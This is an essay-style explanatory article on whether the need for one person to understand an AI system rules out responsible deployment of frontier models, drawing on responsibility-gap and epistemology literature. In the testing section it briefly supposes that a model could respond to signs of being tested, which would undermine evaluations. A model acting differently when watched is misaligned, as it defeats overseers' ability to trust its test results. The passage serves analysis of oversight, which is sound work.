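# Whether requiring one person to understand an AI system rules out responsible deployment of frontier AI

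## The requirement that one person understand the system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the large language models behind current chatbots and software agents. Developers train these models rather than programming them line by line. Training adjusts a vast number of numerical values in small steps until the model does better on a large body of text and practice tasks. The finished model can write, translate, program and operate other software, and some of its abilities surprise the people who trained it.

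Deploying a model means putting it to use, and the obvious case is public release, as an app or as a service on which other companies build products. A developer also deploys a model when its own staff use it, for example to write the company's software or run long tasks on its machines. This internal use can begin before public release, and it can also cause harm.

Much of that harm raises no special puzzle about responsibility. Someone who uses a model to defraud pensioners is responsible for the fraud. It is harder to say who is responsible when a system does damage that nobody intended and nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions for being so. Matthias was writing about machines that learn. In a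 passage quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (2025), he says the gap opens because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, and the ordinary ways of assigning responsibility then clash with people's sense of justice. According to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), Matthias left society with a dilemma. It can keep building learning systems and give up on having people responsible for what the systems do, or it can keep human responsibility and give up the systems.

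The phrase "meaningful human control" was first used to address the same worry about weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By 2014 it was a central theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Article 36's principle was that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore remain morally responsible for them. Writers on cars, medicine and hiring software have since adopted the phrase for the same purpose. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* describes it as naming the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps.

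### The tracing condition

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on its meaning. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tried to supply the missing theory. It argues that a human presence is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is "in the loop" but has no meaningful control. It proposes two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would act differently if those were different. The tracing condition concerns people, and is the one that matters for a system nobody fully understands.

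The requirement that one person understand the system comes from a theory of responsibility for everyday action. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. This requires that the mechanism behind her decision respond to reasons and that the mechanism be her own, which is called the ownership condition. A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which means she sees that her decisions have effects and that others may praise or blame her for them, and her evidence supports both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the condition because she knows she is relying on chance and cannot blame the coin afterwards. A victim of brainwashing does not meet it, however sensibly he responds to reasons, because the reasons are someone else's.

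The word "tracing" comes from a related idea that most theorists of responsibility accept. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be too impaired at that moment to count as responsible for anything. Her responsibility traces back to her earlier choice to drink, which she made knowing that she would drive and might cause a serious accident. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

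The driver needs to know that drinking makes driving dangerous, but she does not need to know what alcohol does to the nervous system. So the example that gives the condition its name supports requiring knowledge of effects, and it gives no obvious support for requiring knowledge of mechanism.

In the drunk-driver case, the same person made the earlier choice and caused the outcome. With an autonomous system, many people usually make the earlier choices, and a machine acts between those choices and the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build up to this case with the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. By default, the pilot defers to the system in split-second emergencies. He has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that it will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this duty, a later collision may trace back to his neglect. But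 he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and sometimes the fault lies with them, or with designers who did not properly understand the system.

Their definition follows. A system is under meaningful human control only if its actions are traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of people who design or interact with it. They spell this out in two sub-conditions, which some human in the design history or the context of use must meet:

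(a) the person knows what the system is capable of and what effects its use may have, or is at least "in the position to understand" these things;

(b) the person realises, or is in a position to realise, that others may rightly blame them or respond to them morally in other ways, given what the system does to the world and their own part in it.

Sub-condition (b) comes directly from the ownership condition. Sub-condition (a) extends the ownership condition from the effects of a person's own decisions to the capabilities and effects of a machine that person may have had only a small part in building.

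### One person, and at the same time

The wording on how many people must understand the system varies, even within the 2018 paper. Its definition refers to "one or more relevant human persons", which could suggest a team whose members each hold part of the understanding. The accompanying explanation narrows this to "at least one human agent" who meets (a) and (b), and the later discussion of weapons requires at least one human to meet both sub-conditions "at the same time". *Meaningful human control* (2021), by Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues including van den Hoven, is also ambiguous. It states the condition in terms of at least one relevant agent and, a few lines later, refers to the relevant "person or persons".

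The strict reading of the definition is the natural one, and the example Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use to explain it leaves little doubt that they intend it. The programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the military commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate it. Nobody intends any misuse. Every relevant fact is available to someone, and someone accepts responsibility, but no single person both sees the weapon's limits and feels bound to act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is "arguably" a responsibility gap.

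Three years later Santoni de Sio and Mecacci described the same structure in a civilian setting. In their example, the managers and designers of an automated car have the technical capacity to avoid accidents but lack the moral motivation, while its drivers have the motivation but lack the skill. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see two bad outcomes. Avoidable accidents may go unpunished, and the driver may be made a scapegoat for something she never had a fair chance to prevent.

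Requiring one person to understand the system is therefore partly meant to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and is not only a way to find someone to blame after an accident. Someone who understands the system but thinks its risks are someone else's responsibility won't use that knowledge to prevent harm.

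This is a good reason to want the same person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but it is less clear how far it goes. In the weapons case, the commanders would meet both sub-conditions without learning to program if the programmers briefly told them what the weapon cannot do and they listened. The word "arguably" is also justified, because the paper's own method leaves room for doubt that the case involves a gap. The reasoning that traces the crash back to the decision to drink might also trace the attack back to whoever sent undertrained commanders into the field with a weapon they misjudged.

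Santoni de Sio and Mecacci restate the condition so that for each relevant action of the system there must be at least one human with both capacities, who could be a different person for different actions. This hardly matters for a drone with one job, but it matters a great deal for a general-purpose model. A doctor might understand well enough what a model does when it summarises patient records while having no idea what it does in a bank. Under the restated condition, neither she nor anyone at the bank would need to understand the whole model. The single-understander requirement, that at least one and the same person understand a system well enough to answer for it, is much harder to meet when "the system" means the model in all its uses than when it means the model in one.

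### What the person has to understand

Sub-condition (a) mentions capabilities and possible effects but not inner workings. A list that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, gives an idea of what they expect. Saxon writes that before using an autonomous weapon, a general must consider its range, accuracy and explosive power, and how these compare with those of a weapon under human operation. She must consider whether it can comply with the laws of war in the particular battlespace, whether the mission calls for closer supervision, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. She must also consider how well its software would withstand enemy tampering and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can meet these heavy demands under present conditions.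 Still, an officer could in principle learn everything on Saxon's list without knowing how the weapon's software selects a particular target.

Other passages suggest a more demanding requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise the ownership condition as requiring the agent to understand and endorse the decision-making mechanism behind her action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis to understand how it works, because otherwise she cannot explain her decision to the patient. The strictest version is in a philosophy of science paper, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts meaningful human control to research. On its account, one or more scientists must be able to trace how the item they study works or unfolds, and the tracing condition fails if one "cannot understand how the behavior unfolds".

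Knowing what a system can do may sometimes depend on knowing how it does it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Someone who knew only its results would have wrongly expected it to recognize huskies in snow. Examining what the classifier was responding to would have corrected the mistake, and so would testing it on huskies in snow, if anyone had thought to do so. This example is the best reason to suspect that the two kinds of knowledge are sometimes linked, but it falls well short of showing that a person always needs to know how a system works to know what it can do.

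The definition requires only that the person be "in the position to understand", so it covers an engineer who has never opened the relevant file but could do so tomorrow. The requirement can be met even if the person lacks knowledge because of laziness or a bad division of labour. It cannot be met where the knowledge does not exist, because then nobody is in a position to acquire it in time.

### The argument

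With these pieces it is possible to set out why a frontier model looks like trouble.

1. If an AI system does harm that nobody intended, someone is responsible for the harm only if at least one and the same person understands the system well enough to answer for it and knows that they will have to.
2. Nobody understands a frontier model.
3. So nobody is responsible for the unintended harm that a frontier model does.
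4. It is wrong to deploy a system that may do serious unintended harm if nobody would be responsible for that harm.
5. A frontier model may do serious unintended harm.
6. So it is wrong to deploy a frontier model.

Anyone who grants the first three steps and the moral premise in step 4 must conclude that deployment is forbidden, since few people would dispute step 5. Those who grant the first three steps but reject the moral premise may allow deployment, but they must then accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Matthias derived the same dilemma from a lack of prediction and control over machines that learn, while this argument derives it from a lack of understanding.

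Step 4 is easy to overlook because the requirement can be a condition on either responsibility or permission, and step 4 is the premise that connects the two. Step 1 uses it as a condition on responsibility, which determines when a person can fairly be asked to answer for a harm but implies nothing about what anyone may do. As a condition on permission, it forbids deployment unless someone understands the system. A person could hold either view without the other. She might think, for example, that nobody is to blame for a freak accident with a new medicine, and that it was still right to sell the medicine.

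Strictly, the tracing condition is a necessary condition for meaningful human control, not for responsibility or permissible deployment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do connect control to responsibility, since they find a responsibility gap in the weapons case because nobody satisfies the tracing condition. They are more careful about permission. In one of their examples, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, for military advantage. In their view, her attack meets both the tracing and the tracking conditions, so the weapon is under meaningful human control. She is plainly culpable and the attack is plainly wrong, so having someone responsible does not make a deployment permissible.

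Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a properly trained commander can reasonably count as culpable for knowingly sending an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. They think the same of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. They consider it more controversial to extend this to the developers of a technology, who have less power over such decisions. If they are right, a person can become responsible for an opaque system by deploying it while knowing that it is opaque, but this knowledge does not make the deployment any less reckless.

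The moral premise has respectable support in the ethics of war. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that war can be conducted justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths that occur in it, and that armies should therefore not use autonomous weapons when nobody could be held responsible for the deaths they cause. But the premise is disputed even in war. Nathan Wood reports that some writers think opaque systems may be used in high-stakes fields only under meaningful human control, and he rejects a strong version of that view for weapons that select and attack targets without human input at the time.

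Outside war, the premise needs a separate argument. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe human control and accountability in civilian life as important values to protect wherever life, physical integrity, freedom or privacy is at stake. Other values can outweigh these, so their description does not support a flat prohibition. The premise would be more plausible if it were limited to high-stakes uses, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same model drafts birthday greetings and advises on drug doses, and its developer can only partly restrict how it is used.

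One could argue for the prohibition without appealing to responsibility, by claiming that deployment is wrong unless someone can prevent the worst outcomes, and that only a person who understands the system can do that. Steps 3 and 4 are then unnecessary, but the argument has a new burden of proof. Teams carry out prevention, and it is not obvious why a team whose members talk to each other would need one member who understands everything.

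### Whose argument it is, and how one might answer it

The six steps are a reconstruction, as no author appears to state them together about frontier models. The requirement comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who had weapons and self-driving cars in mind. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues come close to the claim that nobody understands the system, but they note only that an AI system's decisions may be hard to explain and predict, even for its programmer. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener describes how poor understanding might lead to a responsibility gap. The best-performing systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, so scholars worry that no one meets the conditions of control and knowledge on which moral responsibility depends. Kiener raises this worry in order to reject it.

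Baum, Kiener and colleagues probably come closest to the final step in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). They describe how a person could oversee an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself, by setting out reasons and limits for it in advance and then inspecting and revising. They hold that if present technology cannot meet their standard in a high-risk case, the right response is to defer deployment rather than change the standard. But their standard does not require one person to understand the agent's inner workings, and they warn against a theory of responsibility that demands control over each action, since it would create a responsibility gap "by construction". Work specifically on frontier AI tends to frame the question differently. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) examines which people and institutions hold control and should answer for it, and argues that no one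 is in a position to refuse.

A critic can deny step 2, that nobody understands a frontier model. The argument is valid only if "understand" means the same thing in both steps, and there is reason to doubt that it does. People who find step 2 obvious are usually thinking of the model's internal mechanisms, whereas step 1 is appealing because of cases like the drunk driver, in which knowledge of effects is enough. The critic's reply then depends on whether anyone has that knowledge of a frontier model. That question includes several others: what went into the model's training, which internal mechanisms produce its outputs, what it can do at its best, whether it behaves in use as it does in tests, what effects it will have where people use it, and who will be responsible for them. The critic cannot assume that someone has this knowledge. A tank or a drone has fairly sharp boundaries, and a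 commander can learn what it is for, but it is much harder to say what would count as knowing the capabilities of a system that millions of people use for their own purposes.

Another reply is to reject the requirement. Perhaps several people who each understand a part can be responsible together, as the members of a company or a ministry can. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed responsibility gaps with AI reduce to questions about whether groups can act and to the old problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no single one seems responsible for it. If so, requiring one person to understand everything looks like the wrong remedy. Or perhaps a person can owe others an account of a harm without having understood the system that caused it. Baum and colleagues argue that someone who delegates work to an agent must answer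 for harms within the scope of her role, even when she could not have foreseen them and did nothing wrong, because she had the earlier chance to take precautions. She owes an explanation and a justification, and blame comes in only if these fail.

The remaining option is to accept the conclusion and hold back frontier models until somebody understands them. This option has some support, since Baum and colleagues recommend deferral for high-risk agents that nobody can properly oversee. But deployment includes use inside the developer, and people learn some of what they know about a model by using it. A ban that covered all such use might prevent anyone from ever understanding the model well enough to lift the ban.

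## Kinds of understanding and how they are spread among people

Whether the six steps hold together depends on the meaning of "understand", which philosophers have studied a good deal since the end of the twentieth century. They usually start by contrasting understanding with knowledge of a single fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, while knowing very little about why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding tends to be harder to get, and what people understand tends to have connected parts, like a war or an engine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who knows a lot of facts because he memorised them from a textbook, but seems to understand very little.

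The student cannot do anything with the facts. Catherine Elgin, who helped to revive the subject, holds that people who grasp how things connect can apply what they know to new cases and draw new inferences. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an engine she has never seen, and can predict how changing one part will affect the others. Alison Hills calls this ability "cognitive control". Her example of someone without it is a person who accepts on another's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but who only dimly sees how owing that help makes giving right. Stephen Grimm traces the ability to the structure of the things people understand. Their parts depend on one another, so grasping them means being able to work out what would happen to the rest if one part changed.

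Some philosophers doubt that this makes understanding special. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and Kareem Khalifa thinks ordinary scientific testing already involves the abilities in question. Both sides can still accept, as a rough practical test, that a person understands something to the extent that she can say what would happen if it or its surroundings were different.

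Understanding is also harder to pass on than knowledge. If a clerk tells a traveller that the next train arrives at 4:15, the traveller now knows it too. But when a teacher explains diabetes, her students may not come to understand it as she does. Myles Burnyeat concluded that understanding does not pass from person to person in the way knowledge does. Grimm and others think this contrast is overdrawn, because understanding does pass to a listener with the right background. When a colleague explains that he is late because of "traffic", for example, his listener understands at once.

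Someone who must answer for a system that other people built may know facts about it without understanding them. Suppose an engineer tells a hospital manager that a diagnostic program is unreliable for children. The manager now knows this on the engineer's word and could repeat it at an inquiry, but she may have no idea whether the warning covers a fifteen-year-old or a very small adult. A manager with some medical training might see the answer immediately, so the value of a briefing depends heavily on who receives it.

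### Mechanism, effects and degrees

Understanding a system's mechanism means knowing how it produces its behaviour. Understanding its effects means knowing what it can do and what is likely to happen when people use it. Someone who understands the mechanism can say how the output would change if an engineer removed a component, while someone who understands the effects can say what would happen if tired night staff used the system instead of the day staff.

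Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, draw a related distinction between understanding a thing's parts and causes and understanding what it is for. They borrow an example from Daniel Dennett. Someone who recognises an unfamiliar object as an alarm clock can predict that pressing certain buttons will make it sound hours later. She needs no physics for this, because she assumes that the object is designed as an alarm clock and works as designed. Understanding a thing's effects is broader than knowing what it is for. The clock may also wake the baby next door, and unintended harms are usually effects like this, outside a thing's purpose.

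Knowledge of mechanism seems to carry more prestige than knowledge of function. McCarthy, Courtney and Keil, in *Children's unexpected inferences across knowledge types*, report that children, like adults, think a person who knows how a thing works knows more than a person who knows what it is for. That ranking may help to explain why "nobody understands it" sounds so damning when people say it about a model whose inner workings are obscure. Keil has also argued that people often overrate their own grasp of mechanism. Many think they understand how the pedals drive a bicycle but are badly mistaken, though most of them can ride one well.

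Both kinds of understanding come in degrees. Elgin's example is a second-grader who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape, but the child has some grasp of evolution, and a better one than someone who denies it. *Explicating objectual understanding* grades a person's understanding of a subject by how well she can use a theory of it, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it.

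Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, measures how well a person understands something by how close she comes to complete and fully connected knowledge of it. He argues that context determines how close she must come before others can say she understands it. Primary school teachers discussing an exam may say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, while a committee hiring a biology professor would say the same child does not. On his view, the person must know enough to be likely to succeed at the tasks the context sets, given the necessary skills and reasonable conditions.

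Understanding a system well enough to answer for it can usefully be read as understanding it well enough to decide whether to use it, where and within what limits, and to justify those decisions afterwards. This doesn't require being able to rebuild the system. A person might understand a model well enough to let it sort holiday photographs but not well enough to let it decide which patients are seen first. Nobody fully understands a frontier model, but nobody fully understands much of anything, so this fact alone does little to support the argument that the requirement rules out responsible deployment. A defender of that argument has to show that some task of the responsible person requires more understanding than anyone has.

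### What a responsible person has to know

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, one about control and one about knowledge. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) point out in *The Truth about Tracing* that each has a matching excuse. The first is that I couldn't help it, and the second is that I didn't know it would happen and nobody could have expected me to know. The knowledge condition is called the epistemic condition.

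The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses an accident to explain what a person must be aware of to be blameworthy. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be directly to blame, John plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing (he might have mistaken the button for a light switch), what makes it wrong, and what may follow. Some philosophers add that he must believe he could do something else instead, and others dispute this. None of these conditions requires him to know how the button starts the treadmill.

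Philosophers disagree about how exactly John must foresee the result. Some, including Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas, require him to have in mind an event of the very kind that occurred, such as a broken arm. Others, including Fischer and Tognazzini, think it is enough for him to believe that someone might get hurt. Writers on the subject also usually ask what the person could reasonably have foreseen, rather than what he actually foresaw. In ordinary cases the more general view is more convincing, because a more exact forecast would have given John no new reason to act differently. He should have looked before pressing the button whether the likely injury was a broken arm or a sprained wrist.

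Suppose a woman owns a dog that has twice bitten strangers who came up to her gate. Neither she nor the vet knows whether the cause is fear, pain, or something that happened before she got him. One afternoon she leaves the gate open and the dog bites a passing child. Nobody would accept her not understanding the dog as an excuse, because she could foresee this type of harm and could have kept the gate closed. If anything, not knowing the cause gave her more reason for care, because she couldn't tell which strangers were safe.

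Now suppose the dog had never even growled at anyone. The owner understands no more about why he bites than before, but this time she seems to have the second excuse. Her responsibility must therefore depend on something other than her understanding of the mechanism, most plausibly her knowledge of what the dog was likely to do.

A type of harm can be described too generally, however. Anyone who releases a powerful tool, whether or not it is AI, can foresee that it will harm someone. A description is plausibly specific enough if it would lead a careful person to a precaution. "It may recommend the wrong dose" does this, while "it may do something bad" mostly does not. When enough is at stake, though, even a vague warning can be a reason to wait.

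The same difficulty affects tracing. Vargas argued that people are sometimes to blame for what they do even though the blame can't be traced to any suitable earlier moment. Fischer and Tognazzini replied that there is such a moment if the later conduct is described in the right way. *More Trouble with Tracing* concedes that this reply may work for Vargas's own examples but is less optimistic about it in general. If that doubt is justified, the example of the drunk driver makes tracing look easier than it is, because she knows fairly precisely what she is risking, whereas someone who chose a training method two years before an accident may not.

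The epistemic condition may not require knowledge, despite its name. Gideon Rosen describes a man named Dorfman who plans to poison his wife and buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the arsenic is real, and she dies. Dorfman had no good grounds for believing that it was arsenic, so he did not know that it was poison, but he is as much to blame as if he had known.

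On most accounts, ignorance also fails to excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant, as John might be if he threw away the operating booklet unread. Zimmerman, Rosen and Neil Levy argue that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he was aware at the time that this was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he wasn't, his blame would have to come from an earlier act that he knew was wrong, and there may be no such act. This view would excuse far more people than common sense does, and many philosophers reject it. Even on this view, a developer who knowingly skips a safety test because she would rather not see the result has no excuse, though a developer who never thought of the test might have one.

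### Six questions about a model

These are the six questions that "Does anyone understand this model?" runs together:

1. What went into its training?
2. Which internal mechanisms produce its outputs?
3. What can it do at its best?
4. Does it behave in use as it does in tests?
5. What effects will it have where people use it?
6. Who will answer for those effects?

Most items on Dan Saxon's list of what a general must consider before using an autonomous weapon fall under questions 3 to 5. The weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power belong to question 3, and the possible presence of civilians belongs to question 5. Whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in this battlespace is largely question 4, because good performance on a test range may not carry over. The need for closer supervision, the staff's ability to switch the weapon off at once and the operators' training also affect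 what the weapon does, and they depend as much on the general's own people as on the machine. Only the software's robustness against tampering comes close to question 2, and even there she could rely on the results of experts who had tried to break in. A general could spend months on the list, so understanding a weapon's effects is not easy.

The tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven has the same focus. Its sub-condition on capabilities and effects covers questions 3 and 5. It also involves question 4, because test results are weak evidence of a system's effects if the system behaves differently in use. The sub-condition on blame is question 6. By contrast, "nobody understands these models" usually refers to question 2, or to question 1 when people mean that nobody knows everything the training data contained.

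*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines "comprehension" as the human ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Combining the two makes sense for planning research. In the argument against deployment, it obscures whether anyone can answer questions 3 to 5 without first answering question 2, which is the point that now matters.

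### Whether testing can replace knowledge of the mechanism

The dog owner, who learned what mattered from two bites, and the alarm clock are both examples in favour of testing. Testers can set a model thousands of tasks, try it under conditions like those of its intended use, then run a small trial and watch what happens. They can do all this without looking inside the model. Testing can also uncover things that no study of the mechanism would. Someone who knew the role of every number in a model that summarises patient records would still not know whether nurses read the summaries or just skim the first line.

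But a tester learns what the system did in the cases she tried, while the responsible person needs to know what it would do in cases nobody tried. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include a demand of this kind in their tracking condition, drawing on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and their example of a classifier that took snow for a sign of wolves fails it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* describes a similar medical case, in which a network sorts scans into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information left in the images by mistake. It also describes attacks in which someone alters a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, and the network's performance collapses. Scientists struggle to foresee such failures, partly because they often cannot express in meaningful human terms what the network is relying on.

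The alarm clock comparison is also weaker than it looks. Dennett predicts what the clock will do by assuming that it has a certain design and functions properly. A clockmaker chose the clock's parts so that the buttons would set the alarm. Nobody chose a trained model's internal workings in that way, so there is less basis for a similar assumption about the model.

A defender of testing can rightly answer that better tests, such as one on scans from a second hospital, would have caught each of these errors. But the number of possible tests is unlimited, and looking inside the network would suggest which ones to run. Looking inside might also mislead, and a test would then show the mistake.

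Testing answers question 3 better than questions 4 and 5. A model that passes a test can do the task, but one that fails might have passed with better instructions or tools. For question 3, tests therefore establish a minimum level of ability but leave the maximum uncertain. Question 4 is harder to answer because before release there is no ordinary use to compare with the tests. Any answer has to rest on how closely the tests resemble that use, or on some insight into why the model behaves as it does. If a model could respond to signs that it was being tested, the resemblance would no longer be good evidence. Question 5 involves both problems and also depends on how users behave.

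So answering question 2 is not strictly necessary for answering the others, but it becomes more valuable as the stakes rise and as the tests differ more from real use. Partial answers may be enough. To distrust the wolf classifier, a person needs to know only that it relies on the background. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of its relevant elements. A frontier model could be opaque in this sense to every human being, and people might still find out the few facts about its mechanism that bear on a particular danger. *Epistemic Control* likewise treats control as increasing with scientists' ability to trace how a system works.

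### One person, several people or nobody

How the answers are spread among people is separate from what the answers are. Let K(p, q) mean that person p can answer question q well enough for the intended use, where q is any question relevant to that use. There are three possibilities.

| Situation | Logical form | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| One person understands | ∃p ∀q K(p, q) | Nothing |
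| Dispersed understanding | ∀q ∃p K(p, q), but not ∃p ∀q K(p, q) | A person who has all the answers |
| Missing understanding | ∃q ∀p ¬K(p, q) | Any answer to at least one question |

In any given case, exactly one of three things is true. Either one person can answer every relevant question, or every relevant question has someone who can answer it but no one person can answer them all, or at least one relevant question has nobody who can answer it. Even if every question has someone who can answer it, it doesn't follow that one person can answer them all, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is the mother of everyone.

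"Nobody understands the model" can mean that understanding is spread among several people or that nobody has it, and in both cases the requirement that one person understand the system is not met. People can combine dispersed understanding by talking to each other and writing things down, but if the understanding is missing, somebody has to do research, or the developer has to wait or go ahead without the answer.

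Understanding can also be missing when every part of a system has an expert. Suppose a clinic's telephone service has three parts, each sensibly designed. One turns the caller's speech into text, one condenses the text into a note, and one books an appointment based on the note and the length of the transcript. Amal knows the speech part thoroughly, including that it marks words it cannot recognize and cuts long pauses. Beth knows that the condensing part drops incomplete phrases. Carl knows that the booking part treats a note without symptoms, or a short transcript, as a sign of a minor complaint.

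Now suppose a man calls with chest pain, gasping between words. The speech part cannot make out "chest", so the condensing part drops the phrase. The speech part also cuts the pauses, which shortens the transcript. The booking part finds no symptom and a short transcript, both of which suggest a minor call, so it gives the man an appointment in three weeks.

This service raises six questions, one about each of its three parts and one about each pair of parts. The specialists can answer the questions about the parts, but nobody has considered the ones about the pairs. A service with ten parts would have 45 pairs, and one with a hundred parts would have 4,950. Even counting pairs leaves out some questions, since the harm to the caller involves all three parts at once.

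Amal, Beth and Carl could work out the missing answers in an afternoon, because the answers follow from what they already know. The wording "in the position to understand" makes the single-understander requirement easier to meet here, since a clinic manager who could find everything out by asking the three of them might already count as understanding the service. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to build systems so that users can make such checks without undue difficulty.

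But asking may not be enough. Kelp imagines someone who learns every fact about a subject, each from a different informant, and never connects the facts. He thinks such a person does not understand much. The manager could collect three accurate briefings and still not know what would happen to a breathless caller, unless she or someone in the room thought to put them together.

The parts may also belong to different organisations that have no reason to meet. Critch and Krueger attribute the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 to competing parties' use of automated trading systems. Each firm could have known its own program well without anyone knowing what the programs would do together. They also mention Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that we should expect catastrophic failures by default in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. They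 contrast this with research on highly reliable organisations, which suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident.

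## What anyone understands about a frontier model

Developers and outside researchers published enough in 2025 and 2026 to check whether anyone can answer the first five of the six questions about a frontier model. The sixth, who will answer for its effects, is for people to decide, and no experiment on the model could settle it.

### What went into its training

Developers measure a model's training text, or corpus, in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on two of its models, gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger one. A newer report, *Motif 3* (2026), gives about 12.5 trillion. These counts are hard to compare because each developer divides text into tokens differently. Some of Motif's tokens span several words, and its developers estimate that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion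 tokens by any of the other methods they tried.

At the usual rule of thumb of 0.75 English words per token, Motif's corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 11.25 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 86,000 years to read it and about 188,000 years to read DeepSeek's. The rule of thumb is rough, especially for code and for other languages, but a more accurate one would not make Motif's corpus readable in a lifetime, because 80 years of nonstop reading would cover only about a thousandth of it.

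Nobody has read the whole corpus, which would take 86,000 years, but this shows only that reading is the wrong way to understand it. A developer can understand a corpus by knowing its sources, their proportions and the rules for excluding text, and by searching it for particular subjects. A statistician understands a census in a similar way. She knows which questions were on the form, which households failed to return it and how her office filled the gaps, and she can look up the number of widows in any district. She would learn less by spending the rest of her life reading individual forms.

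A developer knows its training data somewhat less well than a census office knows a population. Census forms have the same boxes for everyone, but web text has none, so someone has to sort it with software and then check the sorting. Auditors who examined C4, a public web corpus, found unexpected sources and questions from the tests that developers use to grade models. They also found that filters had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. A single document can also matter more than one household does in a census. Researchers have recovered passages of training text from the outputs of finished models, and some contained personal information, so a person who has to answer for a model may need to know whether a particular letter is in the corpus.

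Both findings come from earlier work that Islam and Zaman (2026) review in *What Carries Forward?*, their audit of what developers publish about training data. They scored 41 releases from 17 families of models against 24 requirements. All 41 have public weights (the numerical values set in training), so the audit excludes the closed models of companies such as OpenAI. Developers properly reported the size of the corpus for 37 releases, but the mix of subjects for only three and the mix of languages for only two. No release met the requirement on overlap between the corpus and the tests. A missing mark means that the developer has not published enough, and some developers may know the mix without disclosing it. Outsiders still cannot find out, including a customer who must justify using the model. Publication does not improve steadily either. In 24 comparisons between one release and the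 next in the same family, the score fell in 11 and rose in six.

Inside a developer, many people share the work. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 270 people under research and engineering and 48 under business and compliance, and it marks ten of the researchers as having left. After the main stage of training, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The people who built the mathematics expert may know little about what the coding expert passed on. Some people do work across stages, however. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists 11 people for the data in the main stage, 17 for a middle stage and 30 for the last. Seven people are on all three lists, and one of them led the data work for at least two of the stages. Someone like that could have the statistician's grasp of the whole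 corpus. One person may therefore be able to answer question 1 in outline, but the detailed answers are spread among many people, and a few, such as the full overlap with tests, may be missing.

### Which mechanisms produce its outputs

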